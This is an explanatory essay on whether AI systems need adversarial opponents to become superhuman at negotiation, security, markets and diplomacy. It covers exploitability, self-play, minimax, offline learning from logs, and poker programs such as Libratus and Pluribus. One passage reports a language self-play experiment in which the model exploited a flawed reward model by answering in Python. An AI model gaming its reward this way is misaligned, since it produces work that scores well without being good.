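# Does superhuman skill in negotiation, persuasion, security, markets and diplomacy require training against opponents?

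## The question and what would count as an answer

A strategic domain is a field in which the value of a move depends on how other agents respond to it. Negotiation, persuasion, computer security, market trading and diplomacy are standard examples. Mathematics and coding are mostly not strategic. A proof checker, the program that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from the earlier ones, gives the same verdict on a proof no matter who submits it or how many attempts came before. A human bargainer who hears the same opening offer many times will start to answer it differently.

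The question is whether an AI system can become superhuman in strategic domains without an adversarial training partner, meaning an agent that tries to beat the learner during training and can adapt to how the learner plays. The question matters most for general-purpose models, which are large language models trained for many tasks rather than one game or domain.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates the underlying distinction by comparing kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it. The rock's weight and the slope of the ground don't depend on the kicker's plans, but the person may dodge or hit back, depending on what they expect the kicker to do next. In the article's second example, a traveller must choose between three bridges: one that is safe, one with a 10% chance of a fatal rockfall, and one with a 20% chance of a cobra bite. The traveller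 can settle the choice by watching the rocks and snakes for long enough. But if an armed pursuer is on the far bank, the safe bridge is the obvious place for the pursuer to wait. That gives the traveller a reason to avoid it, but the pursuer can work this out too, so more data on rockfalls won't help.

A single field can include both strategic and nonstrategic problems. The same article points out that each firm in a perfectly competitive market can treat all the others as passive features of the environment, so some trading problems are not strategic. Security as a profession is a contest, but an undefended computer network is a static environment that reacts by fixed rules and does not adapt to the learner. *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2018) starts from the usual criterion, that strategic agents respond to beliefs about what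 other agents will do, and notes that a sharp boundary has been hard to draw. When a system gets a good result in "security" or "markets", we therefore need to check whether it faced an opponent.

### Rock-paper-scissors and the basic terms

If a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1 point, a loss −1 and a draw 0, one player's gain always equals the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum. A learner that trains against a partner who always plays rock will learn to play paper and win every round. Paper is its best response, which means the strategy that scores highest against a given, fixed strategy of the other players. The learner's training score is now perfect, but it will lose every round once a rival notices that it always plays paper and switches to scissors.

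Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, using 43 hand-written programs, mostly from a tournament held in the early 2000s, that play matches of 1,000 rounds. A player that always chose paper lost an average of about 614 points per match against these programs, and 999 points to the one that beat it most heavily.

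An opponent that notices a player's habits can be very simple. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) describes a bot that counts how often a player repeats the last move, shifts to the move that beats it, or shifts to the move that loses to it. The bot assumes that the player will follow the most frequent habit and plays the counter. Every use of a habit adds one to its count, so the chance of winning with it in the next round can only stay the same or fall. A winning habit in this game therefore stops working if the player keeps using it, unlike a correct proof, which keeps its value however often someone uses it.

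A player can avoid being exploited by choosing rock, paper and scissors at random with equal probability. To see why, let *r*, *p* and *s* be the probabilities with which the player chooses each move. A rival who knows them gains on average *s* − *p* per round by playing rock, *r* − *s* by playing paper and *p* − *r* by playing scissors. These gains add up to zero, so unless all three are zero, at least one is positive and the rival has a profitable reply. All three are zero only when each move has probability 1/3. If both players choose their moves this way, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing only its own play.

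The largest of the three numbers is the player's exploitability, which is how much a best-responding opponent can gain against a strategy, compared with equilibrium play. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1 point per round, while the even mix has an exploitability of 0. One of the tournament programs plays 20% rock, 20% paper and 60% scissors, so a rival who always plays rock gains 0.4 points per round on average.

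Self-play trains a learner against current or past copies of itself. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), it is attractive because the opponents automatically match the learner in skill, so the practice gets harder as the learner improves. In rock-paper-scissors, however, the simplest version goes in a circle. A learner trained against rock learns to play paper, the next learns scissors, and the one after that learns rock again. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) attributes this to the method's assumption that a player who beats the latest copy also beats all the earlier ones. A common remedy is to train against a mixture of past copies.

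With suitable algorithms, self-play in two-player zero-sum games provably finds a strategy that does not lose on average to any opponent. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) stress in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that self-play no longer guarantees good results when a game involves cooperation with people. This includes mixed-motive games, where the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. Their clearest example is that an agent that learned to communicate only with copies of itself would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

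### Three meanings of "superhuman"

People who call a game-playing system superhuman usually mean that it beats the best human players on average. The word could also mean that the system is safe against any opponent, with exploitability close to zero. For a negotiator or a salesman, it more naturally means getting the best results with the people they actually meet, most of whom are not champions and are not looking for weaknesses to exploit.

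A rock-paper-scissors player who chooses each move at random with equal probability can't be beaten on average, but it can't beat anyone on average either. Its average result against the 43 programs was zero. Greenberg, the strongest program, won an average of 288 points per match against the same field by predicting its opponents' moves, and lost fewer than 4 to its toughest opponent. Another program, Phasenbott, won 232 on average but lost 112 to its toughest opponent. Lanctot and colleagues conclude that average score and robustness are separate measures and that neither is enough alone.

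The three meanings also call for different evidence. Matches against strong players can establish superiority on average. Safety is harder to establish, because a low measured loss may only mean that nobody has searched properly for a weakness. When Lanctot and colleagues trained a set of learning algorithms to beat each program, they found that the best opponent already in the field had achieved, on average, about three quarters of the available gain. The remaining meaning requires a comparison with what the best possible player would have earned from the same people, which nobody knows exactly outside small games.

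Language models already score differently on these measures. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, set models from Google and OpenAI against the same 15 bots that 411 people had played in an earlier experiment, for 300 rounds a game. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than the people did against bots with fixed habits, mainly because they spotted the pattern sooner. Both models and people did worse against bots that tracked their opponent's habits. Simple programs that Wang and colleagues fitted to the recorded play suggest that this is because both predict the opponent without considering that the opponent is also predicting them. So the models were better than typical people at exploiting a predictable opponent, but this does not show that they are hard to exploit.

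*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested the safety side directly, on six newer models. In its game, one player wins by matching the other's choice, and the other wins by mismatching. In equilibrium, the matcher picks each option half the time, even when the matcher's prize for one option is raised, because the matcher's mix depends only on the opponent's prizes. When that prize was eight times the base amount, models that reasoned before answering picked the option with the larger prize 95% to 99.7% of the time, so an opponent who knew this would usually win by picking the other option. About 96% of human subjects had also picked the larger prize in the experiment that Foster adapted.

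When Foster offered the models a random-number tool, an informed opponent could still earn about 4% to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff against four of the six, but gained no detectable amount against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. None of the six is its maker's strongest model, so the exact figures may not apply to the strongest models. Foster also sampled 48 replies from three of the models playing without the tool. In all 48, the model worked out the correct mix of choices in its written reasoning, then argued itself into a single choice. These models had evidently learned the theory but did not apply it when they played.

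It would be unsurprising, then, if opponents in training turned out to be necessary for one kind of superhuman skill and dispensable for another.

### Where strategic skill could come from

Training can involve opponents to varying degrees, so the table orders the possible sources of skill roughly by how large a part opponents play in each.

| Source | Does anything answer the learner's own moves? | Does the opposition change as the learner improves? |
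|---|---|---|
| Text written by people | No | No |
| Logs of past contests | No, they hold replies to other players' moves | No |
| Static environment | Yes, by fixed rules | No |
| Fixed human model | Yes, roughly as a person would | No |
| Self-play | Yes | Yes, but it may share the learner's blind spots |
| Dedicated rivals | Yes | Yes, and it aims at the learner's particular weaknesses |

A human model is a policy trained to imitate recorded human behaviour and used in place of real people. A reward model is similar, but it is trained to predict a score, such as how far a message will shift someone's opinion. Both react to new moves, but they are fixed after training, so a trick that works on them once will keep working, whether or not it works on real people. Logs are even more limited because they contain responses only to moves that someone actually made.

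More training against opponents does not automatically produce more of the desired skill. Bakhtin and colleagues treat imitating people, best responding to imitated people and playing an equilibrium as three extremes, and their training method can produce agents anywhere between them. An agent close to equilibrium play is hard to beat in a zero-sum game, but one close to the best response does better against the people it has modelled, as long as they keep behaving as modelled.

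The rock-paper-scissors field allows a small comparison of several of these sources. Lanctot and colleagues tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, without training it on the game. They showed it the moves so far, asked for the opponent's next one and played the counter. It scored 201 points per match, and when they subtracted its loss to its worst opponent, it ranked behind only three of the 43 programs. Standard reinforcement learners that had practised only against another learner of the same type scored 18 points at best, because they had seen few of the mistakes weaker programs make. A learner trained on the programs scored about 220, but only 120 to 130 against programs held back from its training. The best learned result, 258 points with a worst loss of 11, came from training against a mix of the fixed programs and a rival that was learning at the same time.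 Greenberg and the runner-up, both written by hand some twenty years earlier, still ranked higher.

The Chinchilla result in rock-paper-scissors shows that a system can adapt to an opponent during a match without ever having trained against one, and reading human text seems to teach a fair amount of this skill. But the same model lacked protection against opponents that could exploit it. Its worst opponent took about 46 points from it per match, four times what the mixed learner lost. Rock-paper-scissors is a tiny game, so this result should not be given too much weight.

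### Competition or feedback from the world

Some researchers argue that competition supplies an ever harder curriculum, which human data cannot. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, illustrate this with a one-player version of the board game Go. A lone player trying to surround as much territory as possible should place stones along the edge of the board, and has nothing left to learn after discovering this. Adding a second player with white stones produces a game that has occupied people for millennia. Designing new environments by hand is slow, whereas each improvement by one competitor automatically sets the other a new problem. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that the curriculum "endlessly chases its own tail" in games like rock-paper-scissors.

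Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended if its products become harder for an observer to predict over time, but the observer can predict any given product better after studying more of the earlier ones. They count AlphaGo, the Go program that improved by self-play, as a clear example because it kept producing strategies that beat even people who had learned from its previous ones. They think training on ever larger fixed collections of text is unlikely to produce this property. But they concede that self-play like AlphaGo's is narrow and cannot by itself discover new science.

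In one experiment with language models, competition produced harder questions, but the standard for a good answer had to come from elsewhere. Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, had a single small model play two roles, one writing instructions and the other answering them, and the writer gained whatever reward the answerer lost. The self-play model won 40.1% of its comparisons with the original model, roughly equal to the 40.9% won by a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on a prepared data set. In some runs, though, play decayed into what they call "adversarial nonsense", with the answerer replying to most questions in Python because a flawed reward model gave such replies high scores. They fixed this by rewarding both roles for quality, which meant that the game was no longer zero-sum. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*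 (2026) similarly warns that self-play, without pressure to keep its solutions compact and reusable, can accumulate brittle policies and task-specific hacks.

The other position is that feedback from the world is enough, with or without rivals. Its best-known statement is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). David Silver led the work on AlphaGo and Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, so neither is hostile to self-play. They agree with the first camp that human data is running out and that any fixed method of generating more will become inadequate as the learner improves. They propose learning from experience with grounded rewards, which come from the consequences of an action rather than an expert's opinion of it. Their leading example, AlphaProof, has no opponent. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs and generated a hundred million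 more by working with a proof checker, on its way to a medal-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They place the best-known self-play systems in an earlier "era of simulation", whose agents never progressed from closed games to open-ended problems. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) had already proposed that maximising reward could account for intelligence in general, including social intelligence.

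The two camps agree on more than they seem to. Hughes and colleagues also want learning "in interaction with a source of evidence", and the grounded rewards that Silver and Sutton list include profit, sales and likes, all of which depend on what other people do. A trading system that learns from its own profits in a live market is learning from opponents. The camps disagree about systems that first learn in safer and less expensive settings, from text, automated checkers and frozen models of people. One question is whether skill gained this way holds up against a rival who studies the system. Another is whether training against only human rivals can take a system well past human level, or whether the opponents must improve along with it. If a system that had never met an adaptive opponent in training beat experts who had time to study its play, that would be strong evidence that training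 against opponents is unnecessary. If its advantage disappeared once the experts had studied it, and returned after it trained against rivals who did the same, that would be strong evidence for the competition camp.

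## What game theory proves about learning without an opponent

Mathematics can settle part of the dispute between the two camps. When two players have exactly opposed interests, theorems show how well a learner can protect itself against any opponent and what it must know about the game to do so.

### The minimax guarantee

Suppose a thief can break into one of two vaults, a large one holding three gold bars and a small one holding one, and a guard can watch only one of them. The thief empties an unwatched vault and gets nothing from a watched one. If the thief picks the large vault with probability *p*, the average haul is 1 − *p* when the guard watches the large vault and 3*p* when the guard watches the small one. The lower of these two numbers is highest when they are equal, at *p* = 1/4. The thief can therefore guarantee an average of 3/4 of a bar per night, even against a guard who knows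 the probabilities. A similar calculation shows that the guard can hold the thief to the same average by watching the large vault with probability 3/4, whichever vault the thief picks.

It is no accident that the two numbers match. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that they always do in two-player zero-sum games with finitely many moves. If *u*(*p*, *q*) is the first player's average payoff when the players use the mixes *p* and *q*, his minimax theorem states that

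max over *p* of min over *q* of *u*(*p*, *q*) = min over *q* of max over *p* of *u*(*p*, *q*).

On the left, the first player commits to a mix and the opponent picks the most damaging reply, while on the right the opponent commits first. Both sides equal the value of the game, and a first player who uses the mix from the left-hand side gets at least that much on average against every opponent. In a symmetric game like rock-paper-scissors the value is zero, so this player doesn't lose on average to anyone. The same is true of asymmetric games if the players take each role equally often.

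Self-play can find this mix if the learner keeps its regret low. Regret is how much more a player would have earned by playing its best single move in every round. Suppose two copies play many rounds, the first earns *u* per round on average, and neither has an average regret above a small number *ε*. Then no move would have earned the first copy more than *u* + *ε* against the second copy's average mix, so the value of the game is at most *u* + *ε*. The second copy also had no move that would have pushed the payoff of the first copy's average mix below *u* − *ε*. That mix therefore guarantees a payoff within 2*ε* of the value. Several simple learning rules, including the regret matching used in poker programs, drive average regret towards zero against any opponent, so enough computation brings the guarantee as close to the value as desired.

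This proof is about the average over all rounds. The latest copy may be much worse than that average, as it was when self-play cycled in rock-paper-scissors. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) shows that the simplest version of self-play, in which each copy plays a best response to the previous one, may never settle, even in games where both players can see everything. The counterexample depends on replies that are optimal against the previous copy but poor in positions that copy never reached. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, warns of the same problem in games with hidden information, such as poker.

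None of this requires an outside opponent, and small games can be solved without self-play. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the equilibrium directly from the table of payoffs, as algebra did in the thief example. But using any of these methods requires knowing what happens after moves that a sensible player would rarely make.

### Where the guarantee stops

Minimax play, like the even mix in rock-paper-scissors, guarantees a minimum payoff but not the largest possible one. The thief's mix earns 3/4 of a bar per night against every guard. Against a guard who always watches the small vault, the thief could earn three bars per night by always raiding the large one.

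The floor also depends on having only two players, with opposed interests. An opponent who departs from equilibrium then can't push the other player below the value, because any harm to that player would be a gain for the opponent, and equilibrium rules out such gains. This fails with three players, even if the payoffs still add up to zero. Suppose three people each call heads or tails, and anyone who is alone in their choice pays one coin to each of the others. Everyone calling heads is an equilibrium, and so is everyone calling tails. A learner that has practised with copies of itself and settled on heads will lose two coins per round if the other two players call tails.

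*Securing Equal Share* (2024) reports failures of this kind in two small symmetric zero-sum games with more than two players. None of the self-play methods tested could consistently avoid a negative payoff in the worst case. In one game, which has several equilibria, the methods settled on different equilibria depending on where they started. In the other, they all converged on the same bad strategy, while Hedge, a standard low-regret algorithm, found a good one.

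In mixed-motive games, self-play with low regret may not produce a Nash equilibrium. According to *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023), it converges instead to behaviour that would be stable if a mediator recommended a move to each player, as a traffic light does for drivers. Copies of an agent that train together can learn to coordinate as if they had such a mediator, and this coordination may disappear when one of them plays an unfamiliar opponent. In the paper's analysis, strategies learned in self-play do carry over to new opponents if the game nearly breaks down into separate two-player contests, each with a fixed total to divide, and satisfies a further stability condition. Few real negotiations meet these conditions, since the parties usually negotiate because both can gain.

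### Learning from logs

So far the learner has known the payoffs. In many strategic domains, it has only records of other people's actions and their outcomes. Learning from a fixed set of records, without being able to try anything new, is called offline learning. Strategic and nonstrategic problems differ most sharply in this setting.

Suppose a courier's records contain many trips by the fastest route and none by several others. A learner that assumes the worst about the missing routes will choose the fastest route, even though it has no data on the others. This approach, called pessimism, works whenever the records cover one optimal policy well enough, even if they cover no other policy. Theorists call this condition single-policy coverage.

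Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, showed that the same condition is not enough once there is an opponent. They studied Markov games, in which the players' moves together determine both the payoff and the next situation. To learn an equilibrium from logs, a learner also needs data on every case in which one player deviates from the equilibrium while the other keeps to it. Cui and Du call this condition unilateral concentration, and later authors often call it unilateral coverage.

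A game with only four outcomes can show the problem. Row picks A or B, Column picks X or Y, and the table gives Row's payoff, which is also Column's loss. The logs contain only the pairs (A, X) and (B, Y), and Row's payoff was 0 in both. These logs are equally consistent with two different games.

| | Column picks X | Column picks Y |
|---|---|---|
| Row picks A | 0 (in the logs) | +1 in game 1, −1 in game 2 |
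| Row picks B | −1 in game 1, +1 in game 2 | 0 (in the logs) |

In game 1 the equilibrium is (A, X). Row's payoff would fall from 0 to −1 if it switched to B, and Column would lose 1 if it switched to Y. In game 2 the signs are swapped and the equilibrium is (B, Y). Both games have a value of 0, and in both the logs include the equilibrium, so a learner that faced no opponent would have all the data it needed.

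Suppose that Row picks A with probability *p*. In game 1, Row earns −(1 − *p*) on average if Column picks X and *p* if Column picks Y, so its guaranteed payoff is −(1 − *p*). In game 2, Row earns 1 − *p* against X and −*p* against Y, so its guaranteed payoff is −*p*. The two shortfalls, 1 − *p* and *p*, add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Row can't improve on this by being pessimistic. If it assumes −1 for both missing entries, it will choose *p* = 1/2 and fall exactly 1/2 short in either game. More records of (A, X) and (B, Y) wouldn't help, however many there were.

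*Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration* (Zhong, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) uses this pair of games, inside a larger one with three moves per player, to prove that covering the equilibrium is not enough. Cui and Du's example gives a stronger result, because the logs cover three of the four outcomes. The known payoffs are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the missing one is 0 in one game and 1 in the other. However much data a learner has, the strategies it proposes for the two players have a combined exploitability of at least 0.25 in one of the two games. A single untested deviation can therefore be enough to prevent learning. The same example works if the players move in turn.

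Unilateral coverage still requires much less data than complete coverage. When the equilibrium is a single pair of moves, the learner needs only the row and column of the payoff table that cross at that pair. In a game with 100 moves for each player, that is 199 of 10,000 entries. As Zhong and colleagues explain, the learner can use the row to check that the column player has no better reply, and the column to check the same for the row player, so the remaining entries can be anything. In a game with many steps, the data must also cover every situation that either player could bring about by deviating alone. For a game with *S* situations, *A* and *B* moves for the two players and *H* steps, Cui and Du's algorithm has an error of at most about √(*C*·*S*·*A*·*B*·*H*³/*n*) after *n* recorded games. Here *C* measures how thinly the data cover the least-covered deviation, and is infinite if any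 deviation is missing.

Cui and Du (2022), in *Provably Efficient Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus*, proved that unilateral coverage is also sufficient beyond two-player zero-sum games, when there are many players with mixed motives. The amount of data needed then grows with the sum of the players' numbers of moves, not with their product. Two papers from 2026 still rely on versions of this condition. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* applies it to learning from human feedback when some of the data are corrupt, and *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* applies it to games where each player has some private information.

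These theorems are about finding an equilibrium, which in zero-sum games means being safe against any opponent. They don't apply to a system that only has to do well against people who behave in a fixed way. As Cui and Du note, fixing one player's strategy gives the other an ordinary single-agent problem, for which logs that cover one good policy are enough. If customers never change their behavior, a seller could learn from records of a successful approach, just as the courier does. The stricter requirement applies again once customers start to respond to the seller's strategy.

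### When less data will do

Cui and Du's result describes the worst case, and many games are easier. *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Bai and Jiang, 2023) gives a condition that is never more demanding than unilateral coverage and is sometimes much less so. For each candidate strategy, the algorithm makes a pessimistic estimate of what a player would earn by following it and an optimistic estimate of what the player could earn by deviating. It then chooses the candidate with the smallest difference between the two. Rough information is enough to rule out bad deviations, so the learner needs precise information only about those that might still be profitable given the data.

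In their example, each player has three moves, and the equilibrium gives the row player 0.5. The row player's payoff drops to 0.25 if it deviates and rises to 0.75 if the column player deviates. Suppose the equilibrium makes up half of the logged games and each of the four one-sided deviations makes up one in a thousand. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, reaching an accuracy of 0.01 takes around 10 million records under the bound based on unilateral coverage and around 20,000 under the refined bound. About a thousand records are enough to see that the deviations are bad, and the rest are needed to measure the equilibrium payoff.

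This helps with rare deviations, but not with missing ones, unless the learner can infer their payoffs from something else. The "general function approximation" in the title allows such inference. The learner starts with a set of possible payoff functions, and coverage depends on whether the data are enough to distinguish between them. If Row knew in advance that the two missing payoffs in the earlier example had opposite signs and that A was the stronger move, it could identify game 1 without seeing either payoff. A general-purpose model trained on many texts about bargaining may have useful knowledge of this kind. But that knowledge has to be more than plausible, because the theorem assumes that the set of functions contains at least a close approximation to the true one.

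In practice, it is also hard to tell whether a set of logs is good enough. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, point out that checking unilateral coverage requires knowing the equilibrium that the learner is trying to find. They instead measure coverage around a known reference policy and penalize each player for straying from it. Developers often use the same type of penalty when they train language models on human feedback. But the method finds an equilibrium of the game with the penalty included, and the error bound grows exponentially as the penalty gets weaker. The method is therefore better suited to improving on familiar play than to finding strategies far from anything in the logs.

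### Copying experts who play perfectly

Imitating players who are already at equilibrium does not reliably avoid the problem. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang et al., 2024) showed that a learner can match the experts' results exactly and still be open to arbitrarily large losses when other players deviate strategically. This is because the demonstrations cover only the situations the experts reached, and a rival can steer play elsewhere.

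Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, strengthened this result for two-player zero-sum games. In their example, the learner has unlimited recordings of equilibrium play and knows exactly how each pair of moves leads to the next situation, but it doesn't see the payoffs. Even with all these recordings, no method of imitation can rule out losses on the scale of everything at stake. The experts never enter a certain part of the game, so the learner has to guess what they would do there, and its opponent can profit by leading it there. Someone who had memorised thousands of grandmaster games would have a similar problem if a beginner played a strange opening, because there would be no grandmaster's reply to copy.

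Letting the learner ask the experts questions removes the obstacle. One algorithm computes the best response to the learner's current policy, plays it, and asks the expert what to do in the situations that arise. A second algorithm replaces the best-responding opponent with a policy that seeks out situations where the learner and the expert disagree. The second algorithm needs many more questions in theory, with a bound that grows as 1/*ε*⁸ for a target error of *ε*, compared with 1/*ε*⁴ for the first. In a small test game, it still reduced exploitability where plain copying failed completely. Copying needed less data when the recordings covered the relevant situations.

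### Where the missing information can come from

The results on logs show that a learner needs information about deviations, which doesn't have to come from an opponent. Row's problem would disappear if a rival punished it for playing the wrong move, if a simulator let it try (A, Y) and (B, X), or if someone gave it the rule book. Zhong and colleagues' theorem requires the logged outcomes to follow the real rules of the game, but places almost no restriction on who chose the moves or why. They give the example of two players who pick all their moves at random. Such logs cover every deviation, so a learner can use them to approach equilibrium and become far better than the players who produced them.

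*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes active exploration and access to a simulator as the two usual alternatives to logged data. *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) notes that some of the best-known successes in competitive games had a model of the environment to train on. A chess program can generate any deviation because the rules determine what happens next, but no rules determine how a supplier will react to a negotiator's unusual threat.

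A learner can also build its own simulator from logs. Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, fit a model of the payoffs to recorded comparisons and then run self-play inside that model, without a live opponent. They prove that the result approaches the equilibrium of a game with the same type of penalty for straying from a reference policy. The proof still assumes unilateral coverage of the original logs. Without it, the model would have to guess the missing payoffs, and self-play would find an equilibrium of the guessed game. More computation would not correct the error, because both copies would be training on the same wrong payoffs.

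Real opponents have a practical advantage that the theorems don't cover. Logs of competent play tend to contain few deviations, because competent players avoid moves that normally lose. Random exploration can fill the gaps in a small game, but in a large one it will spend most of its time on moves that don't matter. An opponent that is trying to win looks for the deviations that hurt this particular learner, which makes it an efficient source of information, though the theorems don't imply that it is the only one.

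### Choosing between equilibria

In two-player zero-sum games, it doesn't matter which equilibrium a learner finds. All equilibria have the same value, and each player's equilibrium strategy guarantees that value whatever the opponent does, so the two players can use strategies from different equilibria. In mixed-motive games, equilibria can have different values for the players, and strategies from different equilibria may not form an equilibrium when combined.

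In the standard example, drivers choose a side of the road. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right. If the two sides are otherwise alike, swapping left and right leaves every payoff unchanged, so no calculation from the payoffs can favour one side. A newcomer who expects most other drivers to keep left should keep left too, but only evidence about those drivers can justify that expectation.

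Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, reproduced this in a simulation. Ten agents moved around a grid, gaining 1 point for reaching a goal and losing 5 for hitting another agent. In 20 separate training runs, self-play produced two incompatible conventions, one for each side of the road. The researchers then added observations from an existing group to a newcomer's training. Twenty observations, two for each agent, were enough to guide self-play to a compatible convention but too few to train a good driver by imitation alone. The newcomer learned how to drive from self-play and which side to use from the observations.

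*Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) explains the effect in terms of a "basin of attraction", the set of starting points from which self-play reaches a given convention. Data from the real population enlarge the basin of that population's convention, even if they describe only part of the strategy.

Bargaining has the same problem, with many more equilibria. Suppose two people each ask for a share of 100 coins. Both get what they asked for if the total is at most 100, and nothing otherwise. Every pair of requests that adds up to 100 is an equilibrium, since asking for more breaks the deal and asking for less gives coins away. An agent trained with copies of itself might learn to ask for 70 in the first seat and 30 in the second. Among people who always ask for half, it would get nothing in the first seat and leave 20 coins unclaimed in the second. A few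 records of how these people divide coins would help the agent, but playing better against its own copies would not. Researchers have found the same problem in Diplomacy, where separately trained agents can settle on incompatible equilibria.

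## Training experiments in zero-sum games: poker, Stratego and Go

Two-player zero-sum games avoid the problem of rival conventions, and in theory enough self-play of the right kind makes a learner safe against every opponent. Poker, Stratego and Go are far too large for anyone to complete that much self-play. Programs for these games therefore give evidence on how strong a learner can become without meeting an outside opponent, and on whether it stays strong when someone deliberately searches for its weaknesses.

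### How a poker program learns

Most of the well-known poker programs build on a rule called regret matching. After each round, the learner calculates how much better each move would have done than the one it played. It adds these differences, called regrets, to a running total for each move. In the next round, it chooses only among moves with positive totals, picking each with probability proportional to its total.

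Suppose a learner plays rock in its first round of rock-paper-scissors and loses a point to paper. The regret for rock is 0 because that is the move it played. Paper would have drawn, scoring 0 instead of −1, so its regret is 1. Scissors would have won, scoring 1 instead of −1, so its regret is 2. The learner divides each regret by their sum, 3, so it next plays rock with probability 0, paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3.

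If it now plays scissors and loses to rock, the second round adds 1 to the total for rock, 2 to paper and nothing to scissors. The totals become 1, 3 and 2, so it next plays the three moves with probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. The mix keeps shifting sharply in response to the opponent's latest moves, much as in simple self-play. But as with other low-regret rules, the average mix over all rounds approaches the equilibrium when two such learners play each other.

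Poker is harder because players hold hidden cards and act several times in a hand. In 2007 Martin Zinkevich and colleagues extended regret matching to such games with counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR. CFR keeps separate regret totals for each decision point, which is a combination of the cards a player can see and the bets so far.

A tiny poker game shows one step of this. Two players each put one coin into the pot. The first player gets a strong or a weak card with equal probability, and the second player's card beats the weak one and loses to the strong one. The first player can show the card at once or bet another coin. If the first player bets, the second player must call or fold. A first player with a weak card loses one coin by showing it. Bluffing wins one coin if the second player folds and loses two if the second player calls.

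Suppose the first player bluffs with 20% of weak cards and always bets strong ones, while the second player calls half the time. A bluff then earns −0.5 on average, and the current mix earns 0.2 × (−0.5) + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.9. The regret is 0.4 for bluffing and −0.1 for showing. CFR multiplies both by 1/2, the probability of getting a weak card, and adds the results to the totals for this decision point, so the first player will bluff more. Once bluffs are common enough, the second player's regrets start to favour calling, which makes bluffing less profitable. The players' average strategies settle at the equilibrium, where the first player bluffs with 1/3 of weak cards and the second calls 2/3 of bets.

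In general, the regret that CFR adds for action *a* at decision point *I* is

Σ *π*(*h*) × [*u*(*h*, *a*) − *u*(*h*)],

where the sum runs over the situations *h* that the player can't tell apart at that point. The bracket compares the payoff from choosing *a* with the payoff from the current strategy. The weight *π*(*h*) is the probability that the cards and the opponent's moves lead to *h*, ignoring how likely the player's own earlier moves were to do so. This is the "counterfactual" part, and because of it the learner still collects regrets for lines of play that it has currently given up. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that keeping regret low at every decision point keeps it low for the whole game, so the average strategies approach an equilibrium.

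CFR can train without human games or an outside opponent, but it needs the rules of the game and a second regret minimiser to play against, which adapts to every change in the first.

### Libratus, DeepStack and Pluribus

Three programs from 2016 to 2019 used these methods to play no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players can bet any amount they have. Poker researchers measure margins in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. Professionals consider 50 a sizeable margin. In the two-player game, a player who folds every hand loses 750.

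| Program | Human opponents | Hands | Average win per hand, in thousandths of a big blind | Opposition during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack (2016) | 33 professionals, one at a time | 44,852 | 492 | The other side of a solver |
| Libratus (2017) | 4 specialists, one at a time | 120,000 | 147 | Copies of itself |
| Pluribus (2019) | 5 professionals at a six-player table | 10,000 | 48 | Copies of itself |

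Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus and Pluribus. Both programs used a sampling version of CFR to compute a rough strategy for a simplified game, then refined it during play by solving the rest of the hand. At night during its 20-day match, Libratus also added bet sizes that the professionals often used but the simplified game lacked, and computed replies to them. The professionals' play influenced which bet sizes Libratus added, but the replies still came from self-play.

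DeepStack, from a team in Alberta and Prague, learned from about 11 million randomly generated mid-hand situations rather than by playing full hands. Each situation had its own board cards, pot and probabilities for what each player might hold. A CFR solver calculated the value of every possible holding in each situation, and neural networks learned to predict those values. This was supervised learning from a fixed data set, but it still reflected play against an opponent who has adapted, because the solver improved both sides' strategies against each other before recording the values.

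Pluribus is the more surprising success, because no theorem guarantees that self-play will find a safe strategy for six players. Brown and Sandholm also ran a second test, in which one professional at a time played against five copies of Pluribus. The program won by an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand over another 10,000 hands. Computing its basic strategy would have cost about $150 on rented machines.

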